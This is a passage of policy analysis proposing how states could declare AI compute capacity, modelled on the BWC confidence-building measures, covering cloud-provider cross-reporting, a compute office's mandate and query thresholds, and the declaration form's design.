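Cloud companies could each tell their own government how much capacity they had sold to national-security customers, and the official compiling the return could compare those figures with what the agencies reported. This would catch honest mistakes, and more people would know the true number. If it raised the chance of identifying the user from 0.10 to 0.50, q would fall from 0.2 to 0.12 instead of 0.18. But a government set on deceiving others could order the companies to keep quiet, so the improvement might be smaller in the cases that matter most.

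Someone must also be assigned to analyze the returns, which the BWC's support unit is not allowed to do. Nearly everything outsiders know about data centers comes from images, permits, news and sales data, so a compute office would be almost useless if it could use only the returns, the limit Iran wanted for the BWC unit's compilations. The office's mandate should explicitly allow it to use all of these other sources. The work is affordable, since Epoch AI already does much of it worldwide without any government's authority.

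The office would need the right to ask questions, and states would need to be obliged to answer within a fixed time. The CBMs have no such step for discrepancies that are probably innocent, and compute estimates would produce many of them. If the office sent a query whenever its power estimate differed from the declared figure by more than a factor of 1.4, it would query about two of every ten accurately declared sites. A query therefore could not count as an accusation, and the office should publish its error rates so that other governments would not treat queries as accusations. A state that could not explain a gap might show the site's electricity bills or invite a visit.

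The compute declaration form should not have a "nothing new to declare" box, because a compute figure would be out of date within a year or two, whereas a description of a laboratory may still be roughly right after a decade. For the same reason, a technical body should have the power to revise the thresholds.

None of these changes would give anyone the right to inspect a site, so they would not amount to verification. States could adopt them in a voluntary exchange, and a government that rejects inspections might still agree to answer questions. The line for classified capacity is the most likely to meet resistance, because a state would have to either admit that it has such capacity or report zero, which a leaked contract could disprove.
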